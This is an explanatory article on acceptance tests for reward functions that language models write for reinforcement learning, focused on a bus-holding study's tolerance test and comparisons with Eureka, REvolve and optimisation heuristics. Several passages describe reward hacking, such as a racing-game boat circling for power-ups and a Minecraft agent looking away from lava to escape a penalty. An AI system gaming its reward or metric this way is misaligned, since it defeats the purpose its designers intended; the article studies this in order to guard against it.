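# Acceptance tests for reward functions written by language models, and how they fail

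## Reward functions, the models that write them, and the refinement loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error, and a reward function supplies the score it learns from. Engineers long wrote these functions by hand, but since 2023 a growing body of research has used language models to write them as short pieces of Python code. The resulting rewards range from excellent to useless, so researchers need a way to decide which to keep. One way is an acceptance test, in which they train an agent on the new reward, measure its performance with a separate metric, and accept the reward only if the result compares well enough with an earlier one.

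### Learning from reward

The learner is called an agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state (the joint angles of a robot arm, say, and the position of a cube in front of it). The agent picks an action and the environment moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

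V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Many versions also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A training algorithm runs the agent through many attempts and adjusts the network to favour actions that brought more reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common choice.

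R is the only part of the formula that refers to the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MLREF* that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". This is slightly overstated, because training settings and luck also matter, but the reward function's influence explains why people design R so carefully.

The easiest reward to write is a sparse one, which gives one point when the chair stands on its mark and nothing otherwise. It fits the task closely but is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent moving at random may never get the chair to the mark and earn a point. A dense reward gives credit for partial progress at every step. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows one that a language model wrote for the chair task. It penalizes the distance between the robot's gripper and the chair, adds a bonus when the gripper is close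 and the chair upright, and applies a penalty of five points when the chair tips too far.

Each of those terms is a guess about what will help. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that dense rewards can create artificial local optima, where the agent gets stuck because any small change lowers its reward, or can bias the policy toward a poor strategy. Experts also guess wrong. In a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) in *Eureka*, 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% rated their own rewards sub-optimal.

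### The reward design problem

The best reward function for training an agent need not match the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) demonstrated this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid that had food in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let an agent learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and added up the fitness it gained.

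Rewarding the animal only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best reward in the set gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness measure ignored. Fitness peaked when the difference between these two values was 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some rewards that gave more for quenched thirst kept the animal's thirst quenched far more of the time, but it accumulated less fitness.

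Singh and colleagues called the reward that yields the most expected fitness the optimal reward. Ma and colleagues carried the definition over to reward code. With the average over chance written out, the reward design problem is to find

R* = arg max over R of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

In this expression, R is a candidate reward, and A is the whole training procedure, which takes R and returns a policy. F gives that policy a single score, E averages that score over randomness, and the arg max picks the candidate with the highest average. F depends only on what the trained policy does, not on the reward code.

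Evaluating one candidate reward function takes a lot of compute because it requires at least one full training run. The definition uses an average score, and each run provides only one sample of that score. A different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run, would give a different score.

### Training reward, acceptance metric, true objective

Suppose someone wants a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an Anthropic and University of Edinburgh comparison of reward-writing methods, uses this task to define three terms. The *true objective* is what the person wants from the arm. The *training reward* is the function whose total the agent learns to maximise; for the cube, it might add together terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The *acceptance metric* is the separate measurement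 someone uses to accept or reject the training reward. If the trained arm completes eight full holds in ten tries, it scores 0.8 on this metric.

Papers use different names for the reward and the acceptance metric. The fitness F above is an acceptance metric. In *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write R for the reward and G for a "performance metric" that grades the paths a trained robot takes. The metric can be much cruder than the reward because no agent has to learn from it. For example, a count of successes is adequate for evaluating a trained robot, even though it makes a poor training reward.

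Most test environments also come with a hand-written reward, the *benchmark reward*. Experimenters normally hide it from the designer model, the language model that writes the new reward, so that the model has to start from scratch. Some experimenters then use the total benchmark reward as the acceptance metric.

The metric captures only part of the true objective. A score of 0.8 on the cube task doesn't show how the arm moved, and the arm may have jerked all the way up. Ma and colleagues concede that their own metric, F, "may not fully align with human intent", and a small study they ran supports this. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with a reward selected for forward speed and once with a reward that the designer model had revised using a person's written comments. The second runner was somewhat slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two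 preferred it.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward or metric through behaviour that defeats its purpose. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Under their formal definition, a proxy score and the true score it stands in for are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score.

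The paper's example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's true reward are no longer a hackable pair, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

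When reward functions must pass an acceptance test, the proxy that a policy hacks can be either the training reward or the acceptance metric. If the policy hacks the training reward, it accumulates reward while the acceptance metric stays low, and the test correctly rejects the candidate reward function. If it hacks the metric itself, the test passes a reward function that it should have rejected, because acceptance depends only on that metric.

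Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. In every other case, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, but the theorem doesn't estimate how often training will find such a change.

### The refinement loop

Methods in which a language model writes rewards differ in many details but mostly share one cycle.

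1. **Write.** The designer model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and returns one or more candidate rewards as Python functions.
2. **Check that the code runs.** In the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the code must parse, define a function with the expected inputs and avoid forbidden symbols. It must then run for one step of the environment and return finite numbers of the right shape within 60 seconds.
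3. **Train.** A standard algorithm trains a policy on each surviving candidate.
4. **Score.** The experimenters let the trained policy act and compute the acceptance metric. Some methods have no such metric and ask a person, or a model that can interpret images, to judge the behaviour.
5. **Select.** The method keeps one candidate or several, or none.
6. **Revise.** The designer model receives the scores and other feedback and writes the next round.

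The code check in step 2 takes little compute and now works well. Xie and colleagues found that running the code and returning any error message to the model cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. Training is the step that takes the most compute. An acceptance test belongs in step 5.

Song and colleagues used one of the earliest acceptance tests, in September 2023, with a fixed pass mark. GPT-4 wrote rewards for nine tasks across a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small drone. For each reward, the researchers trained a policy and ran it 100 times from random starting states. They labelled the reward "good" if at least about 95% of the runs succeeded and "bad" otherwise.

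In their running task, the reward and the metric take very different forms. The manually designed reward for the four-legged robot, which they used for comparison, is a weighted sum that adds reward for forward speed and staying up, and subtracts it for sideways drift and turning. The success condition has no weights. After 0.8 seconds to accelerate, the robot must hold at least two metres per second until the five-second mark, stay within two metres of its line and not fall.

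A reward labeled "bad" went back to GPT-4 with the measurements attached, up to five times. When the revisions ran out, the loop ended and the latest reward became the final design, even if it didn't meet the standard.

### Eureka and what followed

Eureka appeared a month later, and much of the work since has followed its design. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the environment's code that defines the state and action variables, then writes 16 reward functions independently. Writing several is partly a guard against bugs, since the chance that they all crash falls exponentially with their number. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

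PPO trains one policy on each working candidate, and F scores the policy. GPT-4 then receives the round's highest-scoring candidate and a "reward reflection", a text record of how the task score and each component of the reward changed during training. The reflection helps GPT-4 locate faults. If a component barely changed, for example, the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on that candidate. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates per task. When they removed the component records from the reflection and left only the task score, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

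After each round of Eureka, GPT-4 builds on that round's winner even if it scored below an earlier one, so the reward carried forward doesn't have to pass an acceptance test. Eureka does apply one to the reward it finally returns, which it replaces only when a round's winner beats the best score so far.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. They also used Eureka's rewards with a staged training plan to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which they describe as a first.

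The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage in some ways. The training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, and each task's normalised score was capped at three times the human level, so a few very large wins could not dominate the average. But the acceptance metric, F, was used both to guide the search and to score the final policies. The 83% therefore shows that a language model with enough attempts can write rewards that score very well on a chosen F. It does not show whether people would like the resulting behaviour.

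Later methods changed almost every step of the cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods, most of which came after Eureka. REvolve replaces the single winner with several evolving populations and can rank candidates by human preference. RDA uses no task metric during the search and instead has a vision-language model score video frames.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a reward for a whole task tends to become very complex, so it splits the task into short subtasks. MLREF, a method by Liu and colleagues, stores reward components in a pool and reuses them. It discards any variant that scores more than a set margin below the best so far, and returns to the previous pool if no variant survives. On 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation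 over strong earlier methods, with much less oscillation from round to round.

### Eight rewards that all ran

Even with a good designer model, reward functions that pass the code check still seem to need further filtering. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a round of Eureka in which the designer model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of simulated exercises for a robot arm. The functions had components for things like reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. All eight passed the code check, and each was then used to train a PPO policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%.

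Luck may account for part of the spread, because each reward trained only one policy and another seed could have narrowed or widened the gap. Poor programming is not an obvious explanation, since Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, wrote every reward in the paper's main experiments. Whatever the cause, the code check did not predict the spread, because it tests only whether a function returns finite numbers of the right shape. A reward that teaches the arm to hover near the button can pass this check as easily as one that teaches it to press the button.

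Eureka handled the spread among the eight candidates by ranking them, keeping the best and asking the model to revise it. But the best of a bad batch may be worse than the reward function the loop already had. A loop that writes one candidate per round can only compare the new score with an old one, and someone has to decide how far below the old score the new one may fall.

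## The tolerance test in the bus-holding study

Yu, Wang and Ma (2024), from a civil engineering department in Hong Kong, used a one-candidate loop of this kind with an explicit tolerance in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Generic Bus Holding Control Strategies*. They had a language model write rewards for a controller that decides when buses should wait at stops. They trained a policy on each new reward and accepted the reward only if passengers' average travel time was at most 10% longer than under the last accepted one. They first posted the paper in October 2024, added many tests in an April 2025 revision, and published it in the journal *Transportation Research Part E* in August 2025.

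### Bus bunching and holding

Buses on a busy line don't stay evenly spaced. When a bus falls slightly behind, more people have time to gather at the next stop, and boarding them delays it further. The bus behind it has fewer people to board, so it catches up. Eventually the two run close together with a long gap ahead of them, which transport engineers call bus bunching. Wang and Sun (2021), in *Reducing Bus Bunching with Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe bus operation as unstable by nature because passenger demand and traffic are so uncertain.

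*Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (2026) lists several remedies for bunching: skipping stops, limiting boarding, changing speeds, giving buses priority at traffic signals and turning some buses back early. Another remedy is holding, in which the operator briefly keeps a bus at a stop to even out the gaps in front of and behind it. Holding shortens the wait for people at later stops but lengthens the ride for everyone already on board, so a controller that holds buses too much can make the service worse.

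In the bus study, each stop is an agent, and all the stops share one neural network. Once passengers have boarded, the policy chooses between holding the bus for five seconds and letting it go. It repeats this choice until it releases the bus or reaches a limit of 90 seconds. In the simplest test, its only inputs are the distance to the bus ahead, the distance to the bus behind and the number of passengers on board.

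Average travel time, measured from when a passenger reaches the stop to when they get off, is a natural acceptance metric because it includes both waiting and holding. It is a poor training reward because the effect of one five-second hold appears only much later, mixed with the effects of hundreds of other holds. When Yu and colleagues trained an agent on total travel time, it learned to hold buses for 89 seconds on average, almost the maximum. Passengers' trips then averaged 2,190 seconds, compared with 1,659 seconds without holding.

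Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a dense reward to train on instead.

### The four modules

The designer model plays four parts, each with its own prompt.

| Module | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initializer | The task, definitions of terms, the variables the code may use, and rules for the output | The first reward |
| Analyzer | The total reward in each training episode, up to 50 steps from a test run, and the final test results | A short diagnosis with suggestions |
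| Modifier | The initializer's information, the current reward and the analyzer's suggestions | A candidate reward |
| Refiner | The initializer's information, the last accepted reward with its suggestions, and the failed candidate with its test results | A replacement candidate |

The prompts for writing code require the model to begin with its reasoning, written as comments, and to explain the code as it goes. The model must also keep the reward values within a sensible range and leave no numbers for a person to tune.

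The analyzer's prompt describes what the policy did but doesn't include the code of the reward that trained it. Yu and colleagues took this division of labour from *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that writes rewards for the video game Minecraft. Each prompt is simpler because one call handles data and another handles code. The drawback is that the analyzer recommends changes to a formula that isn't in its prompt, and the modifier has to work out how to apply them.

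The initializer, analyzer and modifier would make a complete loop without the refiner. Yu and colleagues added it because language models sometimes misunderstand a prompt or write a poor reward, and without a check the next round would build on the flawed reward.

### Algorithm 2, line by line

Algorithm 2 in the paper gives the full procedure in pseudocode. Its inputs are the task, the environment, the rules for reward code, the acceptance criterion and a maximum number of iterations, N. It runs the following steps in order:

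1. **Set up an untrained network.** Every candidate starts training from this same point, so no candidate inherits what an earlier policy learned.
2. **Write the first reward, R₀,** with the initializer.
3. **Train a policy on R₀,** recording how the total reward changes over training.
4. **Test that policy,** recording its actions and its score.
5. **Ask the analyzer for suggestions** based on those records.
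6. **Begin iteration i.** The modifier takes the last accepted reward, Rᵢ₋₁, and the suggestions that go with it, and writes a candidate.
7. **Train and test** a policy on the candidate.
8. **Compare its score with the criterion.** If the score is too much worse than the one for Rᵢ₋₁, enter an inner loop.
9. **In the inner loop, call the refiner** for a new candidate, then train and test a policy on that one too. Repeat until a candidate meets the criterion.
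10. **Accept the candidate that passed.** Its code becomes Rᵢ, and its policy, training record, test record and score become those of iteration i.
11. **Ask the analyzer for suggestions** about Rᵢ, and go back to step 6 until i reaches N.

The procedure returns the last accepted reward, R_N, and the policy trained on it.

The criterion in step 8 comes in two forms. Write T_prev for the total or average travel time under the last accepted reward and T_new for the time under the candidate. The loop accepts the candidate if

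T_new ≤ s₁ × T_prev, or alternatively T_new ≤ T_prev + s₂

where s₁ is a number slightly above 1 and s₂ a number slightly above 0. Both are tolerances, which the paper calls slack parameters. The first allows a loss in proportion to the previous score and the second allows a fixed number of seconds. Yu and colleagues suggest tightening the tolerance as the search goes on, but in the single-line experiment they fixed s₁ at 1.10. After a score of 1,336 seconds, for example, the next candidate would pass with anything up to about 1,470.

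R₀ is not tested. Its score becomes the first comparison score, so a poor one makes the first test easy to pass. The comparison score is always the last accepted score, not the best so far, so small tolerated losses can add up. Algorithm 2 also returns the most recent reward, even if an earlier iteration did better, whereas Eureka returns the best reward it has found.

After a rejection, the loop returns to Rᵢ₋₁. The refiner gets that reward again, the suggestions that led to the failed candidate, and the failed candidate itself, which the prompt labels a "failure modification" to avoid. A simple filter would discard the failed candidate, but here it gives the refiner an example of one unsuccessful way to follow the suggestions. However, the analyzer doesn't examine the failed policy, so the refiner gets its test results without a diagnosis. The prompt reports that those results were worse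 than the previous reward's but has no field for the score the new candidate must reach. It also includes only the latest failure, so by the third attempt it no longer includes the first.

The inner loop also has no limit on attempts, so Algorithm 2 never finishes if no candidate passes. If scores vary from run to run, a mediocre candidate may eventually pass by luck. Each attempt requires a full training run, which in this study meant 70 episodes of up to four simulated hours each.

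### Results on a single line

The first experiment used an artificial circular route 10.66 kilometres long, with eight stops and six buses that moved at a constant 20 kilometres per hour. Passengers arrived at random, averaging 40 to 180 an hour depending on the stop, and demand rose and fell over four hours to imitate a morning rush. Each passenger took three seconds to board. Buses had no capacity limit and traffic never slowed them, so the only randomness came from the passengers.

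Yu and colleagues ran the loop for ten iterations from two starting points. In the cold start, GPT-4 wrote R₀ from scratch. In the warm start, R₀ was a reward designed by experts, which encourages the policy to even out the gaps ahead of and behind each bus.

The researchers then tested each controller with 30 random seeds. The warm-start policy had the shortest average travel and waiting times. Compared with the best of three expert-designed rewards, it cut travel time by 3.73% and waiting time by 12.29%. It also beat controllers that plan holds with a mathematical model of the line, including two designed to cope with uncertain demand.

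An earlier version of the paper gave one result per controller, and its margins over the expert rewards were about twice as large, at 7.79% for travel time and 21.20% for waiting. These figures still matter because the later comparisons on this line reuse the same test run.

| Controller, single test run | Average travel time (s) | Average wait (s) | Average hold (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement loop, warm start | 1,331.27 | 212.27 | 14.63 |
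| Feedback rule | 1,334.99 | 216.16 | 14.06 |
| Refinement loop, cold start | 1,335.91 | 218.27 | 13.55 |
| Best expert-designed reward | 1,443.77 | 269.38 | 21.41 |
| No holding | 1,658.91 | 492.72 | 0 |
| GPT-4 choosing each hold itself | 1,958.47 | 694.38 | 12.74 |
| Reward based on total travel time | 2,190.19 | 683.09 | 89.42 |

The last rows are good evidence that it is better to have the language model write a reward than control the buses. When GPT-4 controlled the buses, it held them for about as long as the best controllers did, but evidently at the wrong times, and passengers would have been better off with no control.

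The learned policies look less impressive beside the feedback rule, which involves no learning. If the gap behind a bus is larger than the gap in front, the rule holds the bus until that is no longer true or 90 seconds have passed. On this run it came within four seconds of the warm-start policy and slightly beat the cold-start one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule does well on such a simple line. The experiment can therefore show that the loop reaches a good reward without expert help, but it can't easily show that the reward is better than what a transport engineer would have tried first. Their larger simulations are a harder test of that, though average travel time is harder to interpret in the two-line system because some passengers never finish their trips.

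### Removing the refiner

Yu and colleagues ran the loop without the refiner to find out what the acceptance test contributed. Every modification then went straight into the next iteration. From a cold start, average travel time was 1,511.76 seconds, compared with 1,335.91 with the refiner. The unfiltered loop still beat no holding, but it did worse than the expert-designed reward that GPT-4 was supposed to replace.

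The paper reports that removing the refiner worsens performance by 13.56%. That figure compares the cold start without the refiner to the warm start with it, which had the advantage of starting from an expert's reward. Comparing cold starts with and without the refiner gives about 13.2%, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that the ablation (the removal of one part to see what it did) used only one test seed, number 70, while the main comparison used 30. Variation between test runs probably can't explain the whole 13% gap. In the two-line system, where Yu and colleagues do report the spread over 30 seeds, the average travel time of their trained policy varied by only about 1% from seed to seed. But a test seed changes only the passengers in a test of the finished policy. Training the policy again, or asking GPT-4 for another sequence of rewards, could change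 the result by far more, and repeated tests of the same policy can't measure that variation.

The two arms also differ in more than the acceptance test. With the refiner, GPT-4 wrote 14 rewards over the ten iterations, while a loop without it needs only ten, so the loop with the refiner had a few more chances to find a good one. The loop without the refiner reports its final reward, so a single bad modification in the tenth iteration would ruin its score. Keeping the best reward seen would protect against that without extra computation. The experiment would be more informative with a third arm that tested 14 rewards from GPT-4 and returned the best.

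So the ablation is decent evidence that a loop shouldn't accept every modification GPT-4 proposes. It is much weaker evidence that this test, with its 10% tolerance and its prompt about failures, works better than simpler ways of avoiding the same losses.

### Filter, tips and critic

Yu and colleagues also compared the refiner with three alternatives, which they call "filter", "tips" and "critic". This comparison also used one test seed, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods. Two of the alternatives come from earlier papers, and examining how they work is more useful than the ranking for understanding what a tolerance test adds.

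The filter idea is to have the model write several rewards and keep the one that performs best. The bus study traces it to Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, a Google DeepMind paper whose first author is a different Yu. In that paper, choosing the best of several was a way to measure reliability, not part of the method. The researchers generated ten responses for each of 17 robot tasks, ran each response 50 times, and plotted the share of tasks the system could solve if someone picked the best of N attempts. The language model set the weights and targets of ready-made reward terms, and a planning program used them to work out the movements as the robot went along, without training a policy.

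A filter compares the candidates in a round with one another, as Eureka does, while the refiner compares each candidate with its predecessor. A tolerance test can therefore reject a whole batch of bad rewards, but the number of training runs it needs is unpredictable.

The critic comes from the Minecraft system, whose training procedure is close to Algorithm 2 but has the check in a different place. The critic is a second language model that reads each reward function before training and looks for bugs, mismatches between the code and its stated reasoning, and facts about the game that the code ignores. If it finds a problem, the designer model revises the code, and this can repeat for up to three reviews. Training then goes ahead even if the last review found problems, and no later step checks whether the new policy is better than the old one.

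Reading code takes little effort and does catch real mistakes. Li and colleagues describe how the designer model could write a penalty for "magma" when the game's name for the hazard is "lava", so the penalty would never apply. On a task of finding diamond ore underground, adding the critic raised the success rate from 35.1% to 40.5% without an analyzer, and from 43.1% to 45.2% with one.

But some faults appear only in behaviour. The same Minecraft agent lost reward whenever lava stayed in view, a penalty that looked reasonable in the code. The agent learned to look straight up or down to avoid seeing lava, which stopped it exploring. The analyzer found the problem after training, in records of failed attempts. An acceptance test on the success rate could also have caught it, if the rate fell by more than the tolerance.

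The tolerance test can also accept a reward with apparent flaws in its code. In the bus study's two-line system, the final accepted reward compares every gap between buses with an ideal of 1,650 metres. In a comment beside that number, GPT-4 called it an example value that should be set to suit the particular bus system, although the prompt had forbidden numbers that need tuning. Another line raises the penalty for holding at "peak times", which the code identifies by checking whether the bus has already waited more than 60 seconds, a condition unrelated to the time of day. A critic might well have flagged both problems, but the reward passed the tolerance test because the policy trained on it had the lowest average travel time of any controller in that system.

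### How many rewards each model needed

Yu and colleagues repeated the cold start with four other language models. If every modification passed on the first try, a search would need about ten rewards, so a higher count means more rejections or more code that failed to run.

| Designer model | Average travel time (s) | Rewards written | Rewards with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,335.91 | 14 | 0 |
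| GPT-3.5 | 1,358.53 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,372.83 | 38 | 0 |
| Claude-Opus | 1,376.18 | 32 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1,658.91 | 22 | 4 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now. It was weakly supported even then, because the study shows only one search for each model. The results on syntax errors are especially out of date, but the uneven results of Claude Opus 5's button-pressing rewards suggest that a performance test is still needed.

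GPT-4o made no syntax errors but still needed 38 rewards, so the test must have rejected more than two dozen policies after full training runs. GPT-4o's rewards may have been erratic, or one early policy may have scored unusually well, perhaps by luck, and few later candidates came within 10% of it. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Yu and colleagues report that Claude-Opus didn't meet the criterion for the tenth iteration within a reasonable number of attempts, and they show only nine iterations for it. They must have stopped the search themselves, since Algorithm 2 has no rule for doing so. The criterion doesn't seem to have been especially strict. If the 1,376 seconds in the table was the comparison score, a candidate needed to stay below about 1,514, and the expert-designed reward scored 1,444. Stopping did no harm because the loop still had the ninth reward.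 The algorithm could have included this fallback by limiting the number of attempts.

Gemini's search completed all ten iterations, but its final policy had learned to let every bus go immediately. The average hold is zero seconds, and travel time, waiting time and variation in gaps are exactly the same as on the line with no holding. The first reward may already have taught the policy to do nothing, in which case every later reward that did the same would match its predecessor's score and pass. Or the search may have started with a better policy and worsened in steps of less than 10%. Algorithm 2 permits both, because it never compares a candidate's score with the score for no holding.

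## Which score to compare with, and how much tolerance to allow

An acceptance test has two settings, the comparison score and the tolerance. Yu and colleagues compared each candidate with the last accepted reward and allowed a 10% loss. Other systems use the best score so far, the average of a population or a fixed target, and many allow no loss. These choices determine how freely a search can explore and how bad a reward it can end up with.

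### Why accept a loss at all

A test with zero tolerance can reject a good change to a reward, because the change may make the policy worse at first. Suppose GPT-4 adds a penalty for holding crowded buses but sets it too high, and average travel time rises from 1,400 to 1,480 seconds. A test with a 10% tolerance would keep the penalty, and if the next revision halves its weight, travel time might fall to 1,350 seconds.

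Researchers in combinatorial optimisation have studied this problem for decades. They look for the best arrangement among a huge but finite number, such as the shortest tour of 442 cities. Their simplest method, local search, makes a small random change to the current solution and keeps it only if the solution improves. It gets stuck when no single small change helps, even if much better solutions exist.

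Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi offered a way out in *Optimization by simulated annealing* (1983), which draws an analogy with the annealing of solids. Simulated annealing accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ / c)

Here c is a "temperature" that usually falls during the search, so large losses become rarer. Dueck and Scheuer took the chance out of this step in *Threshold accepting* (1990). Their rule accepts a new solution whenever

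C(new) − C(current) ≤ h

where C is the cost and h is a threshold that they never raised during a search. Yu and colleagues' test with a fixed number of seconds has the same form. Dueck then changed the comparison score. His record-to-record travel, from *New optimization heuristics. The great deluge algorithm and the record-to-record travel* (1993), measures the loss from the best solution so far, which he called the record.

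Althöfer and Koschnick (1991), in *On the Convergence of "Threshold Accepting"*, give a small example that shows why the threshold is hard to set. Five solutions lie in a row, and the search can move only between neighbours:

u (cost 0) – v (cost 3) – x (cost 2) – y (cost 4) – z (cost 1)

The best solution is u. A search at z must accept a loss of 3 to leave, so any smaller threshold traps it there. But a threshold of 3 also lets the search leave u. Althöfer and Koschnick show that if the search starts at random and the threshold only falls, it ends at y or z with probability at least one quarter.

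Record-to-record travel works well on this example with a fixed margin of 3. From z the record is 1, so the search may visit any solution with a cost of up to 4, which includes every solution in the row. Once the search reaches u, the record drops to 0 and the limit to 3, so y, which has a cost of 4, is permanently excluded.

One toy example can't settle which rule is better, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *A comparison of acceptance criteria for the adaptive large neighbourhood search metaheuristic* (Santini, 2018) ranked many acceptance rules inside one search method. Versions of all three ideas reached the top group, and no other rule consistently beat one version of record-to-record travel.

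These results apply only loosely to reward design. A routing program can try a huge number of solutions quickly, while the bus study's loop ran for ten iterations and needed a full training run for every candidate. A designer model also uses the feedback to choose what to fix, rather than making small random changes.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its method stores every reward in a tree, where each revision branches from the reward it came from. A reward's value in the tree depends partly on its best descendant, so a poor reward can remain a candidate if one of its revisions does well. Rarely visited branches get a bonus that shrinks as the search goes on. Gao and colleagues replaced this selection rule with a greedy one and with two fixed search orders, and each replacement did significantly worse on at least one of three robot tasks.

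That is some evidence against always following the current leader, but it may not generalise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran RF-Agent and five other published methods with the same designer model and found no consistent advantage for RF-Agent. It also found diminishing returns from later rounds, probably because most revisions only retune the weights of existing terms. If so, the bold changes that need a generous tolerance are fairly rare.

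### Drift

A tolerance creates a problem when the comparison score is the last accepted one. Suppose the first reward scores T₀ and the loop then accepts n rewards in a row, each worse than the one before by the full tolerance δ. The final score is

T₀ × (1 + δ)ⁿ

With a 10% tolerance and ten iterations, the multiplier is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. The average travel time could rise from 1,400 seconds to about 3,630 seconds even though every reward passed the test.

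The bus line itself would probably limit the damage before then. Even the policy trained on total travel time, which held buses nearly to the limit, averaged only 2,353 seconds over 30 test seeds. But a much smaller drift would still do harm. In the same tests, Yu and colleagues measured 1,343 seconds for their warm-start policy and 1,607 with no holding. Accepting two losses of 10% would raise 1,343 seconds to about 1,625, which is worse for passengers than no holding.

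The test does not rule out drift, but Yu and colleagues did not observe it in their main searches. From both the cold start and the warm start, GPT-4's accepted rewards improved over the iterations and then levelled off. The study has no clear case of drift, though Gemini's do-nothing policy is a possible example.

Comparing with the best score so far keeps losses from accumulating. Every accepted reward then scores at most 1.1 times the best, and the best never gets worse. A search that starts at 1,400 seconds can't accept anything above 1,540, however long it runs. The drawback is that it can no longer accept two large losses in a row on the way to something better, but that seems minor with only ten iterations.

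The other remedy is to keep the last accepted score and shrink the tolerance, as Yu and colleagues suggest. If the tolerances in successive rounds are δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the worst possible drift satisfies

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≤ exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …)

so drift has a ceiling whenever the tolerances add up to a finite total. Tolerances of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%. The exact product is about 1.21, so 1,400 seconds could become at most about 1,700.

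Other schedules give weaker protection. *Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search for Vehicle Routing Problems with Transshipment Facilities* (2021) describes a linear schedule, in which the threshold falls by equal steps. Ten rounds with tolerances of 10%, 9%, 8% and so on down to 1% still allow a total loss of 70%. Even a tolerance that shrinks towards zero may fail to cap the drift. If round n allows 10% divided by n, the tolerances have an infinite sum, so the possible loss keeps growing, though slowly.

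Halving the tolerance makes the test practically strict by the tenth round, when the tolerance is about 0.02%, or less than a third of a second on a 1,400-second trip. The loop could then easily stall, as Claude-Opus's search did even with a fixed 10% tolerance.

Some optimisation methods avoid this by letting the tolerance rise again. *Close-enough general routing problem for multiple unmanned aerial vehicles in monitoring missions* (2026) describes a drone-routing search that accepts a plan if its cost is at most η times the best so far. The search adjusts η and raises it after a set number of rejections. Because each plan is always compared with the best so far, a temporary increase in η doesn't compound from one acceptance to the next.

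*Old Bachelor Acceptance* is a family of rules for searches with a fixed time limit. The threshold adjusts automatically, can rise or fall, and can become negative, in which case a new solution must beat the current one by a margin.

Whichever score a loop compares with, it can also save the best reward it has tested and return that one. Drift then still wastes training runs, but it can't lower the final measured score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, five of which return the best reward of the whole search.

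### Population averages and fixed targets

REvolve divides its rewards into groups called islands and adds a new reward to an island only if its score is at least as good as the island's mean. This allows some tolerance without anyone having to choose a number. If four rewards on an island give travel times of 1,340, 1,380, 1,450 and 1,510 seconds, the mean is 1,420, and a new reward at 1,410 is accepted although it is 5% worse than the best. The tolerance narrows as the island's scores converge.

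The mean can't get worse either, as long as a new reward never replaces one that scored higher. An island needs several members for this to work, because the mean of a single member is just that member's score. REvolve originally spread sixteen rewards over thirteen islands. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* generated only eight candidates a round, so it cut the islands to three. With that setting, REvolve was the strongest of the six published methods on three of four groups of tasks, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to the island mean.

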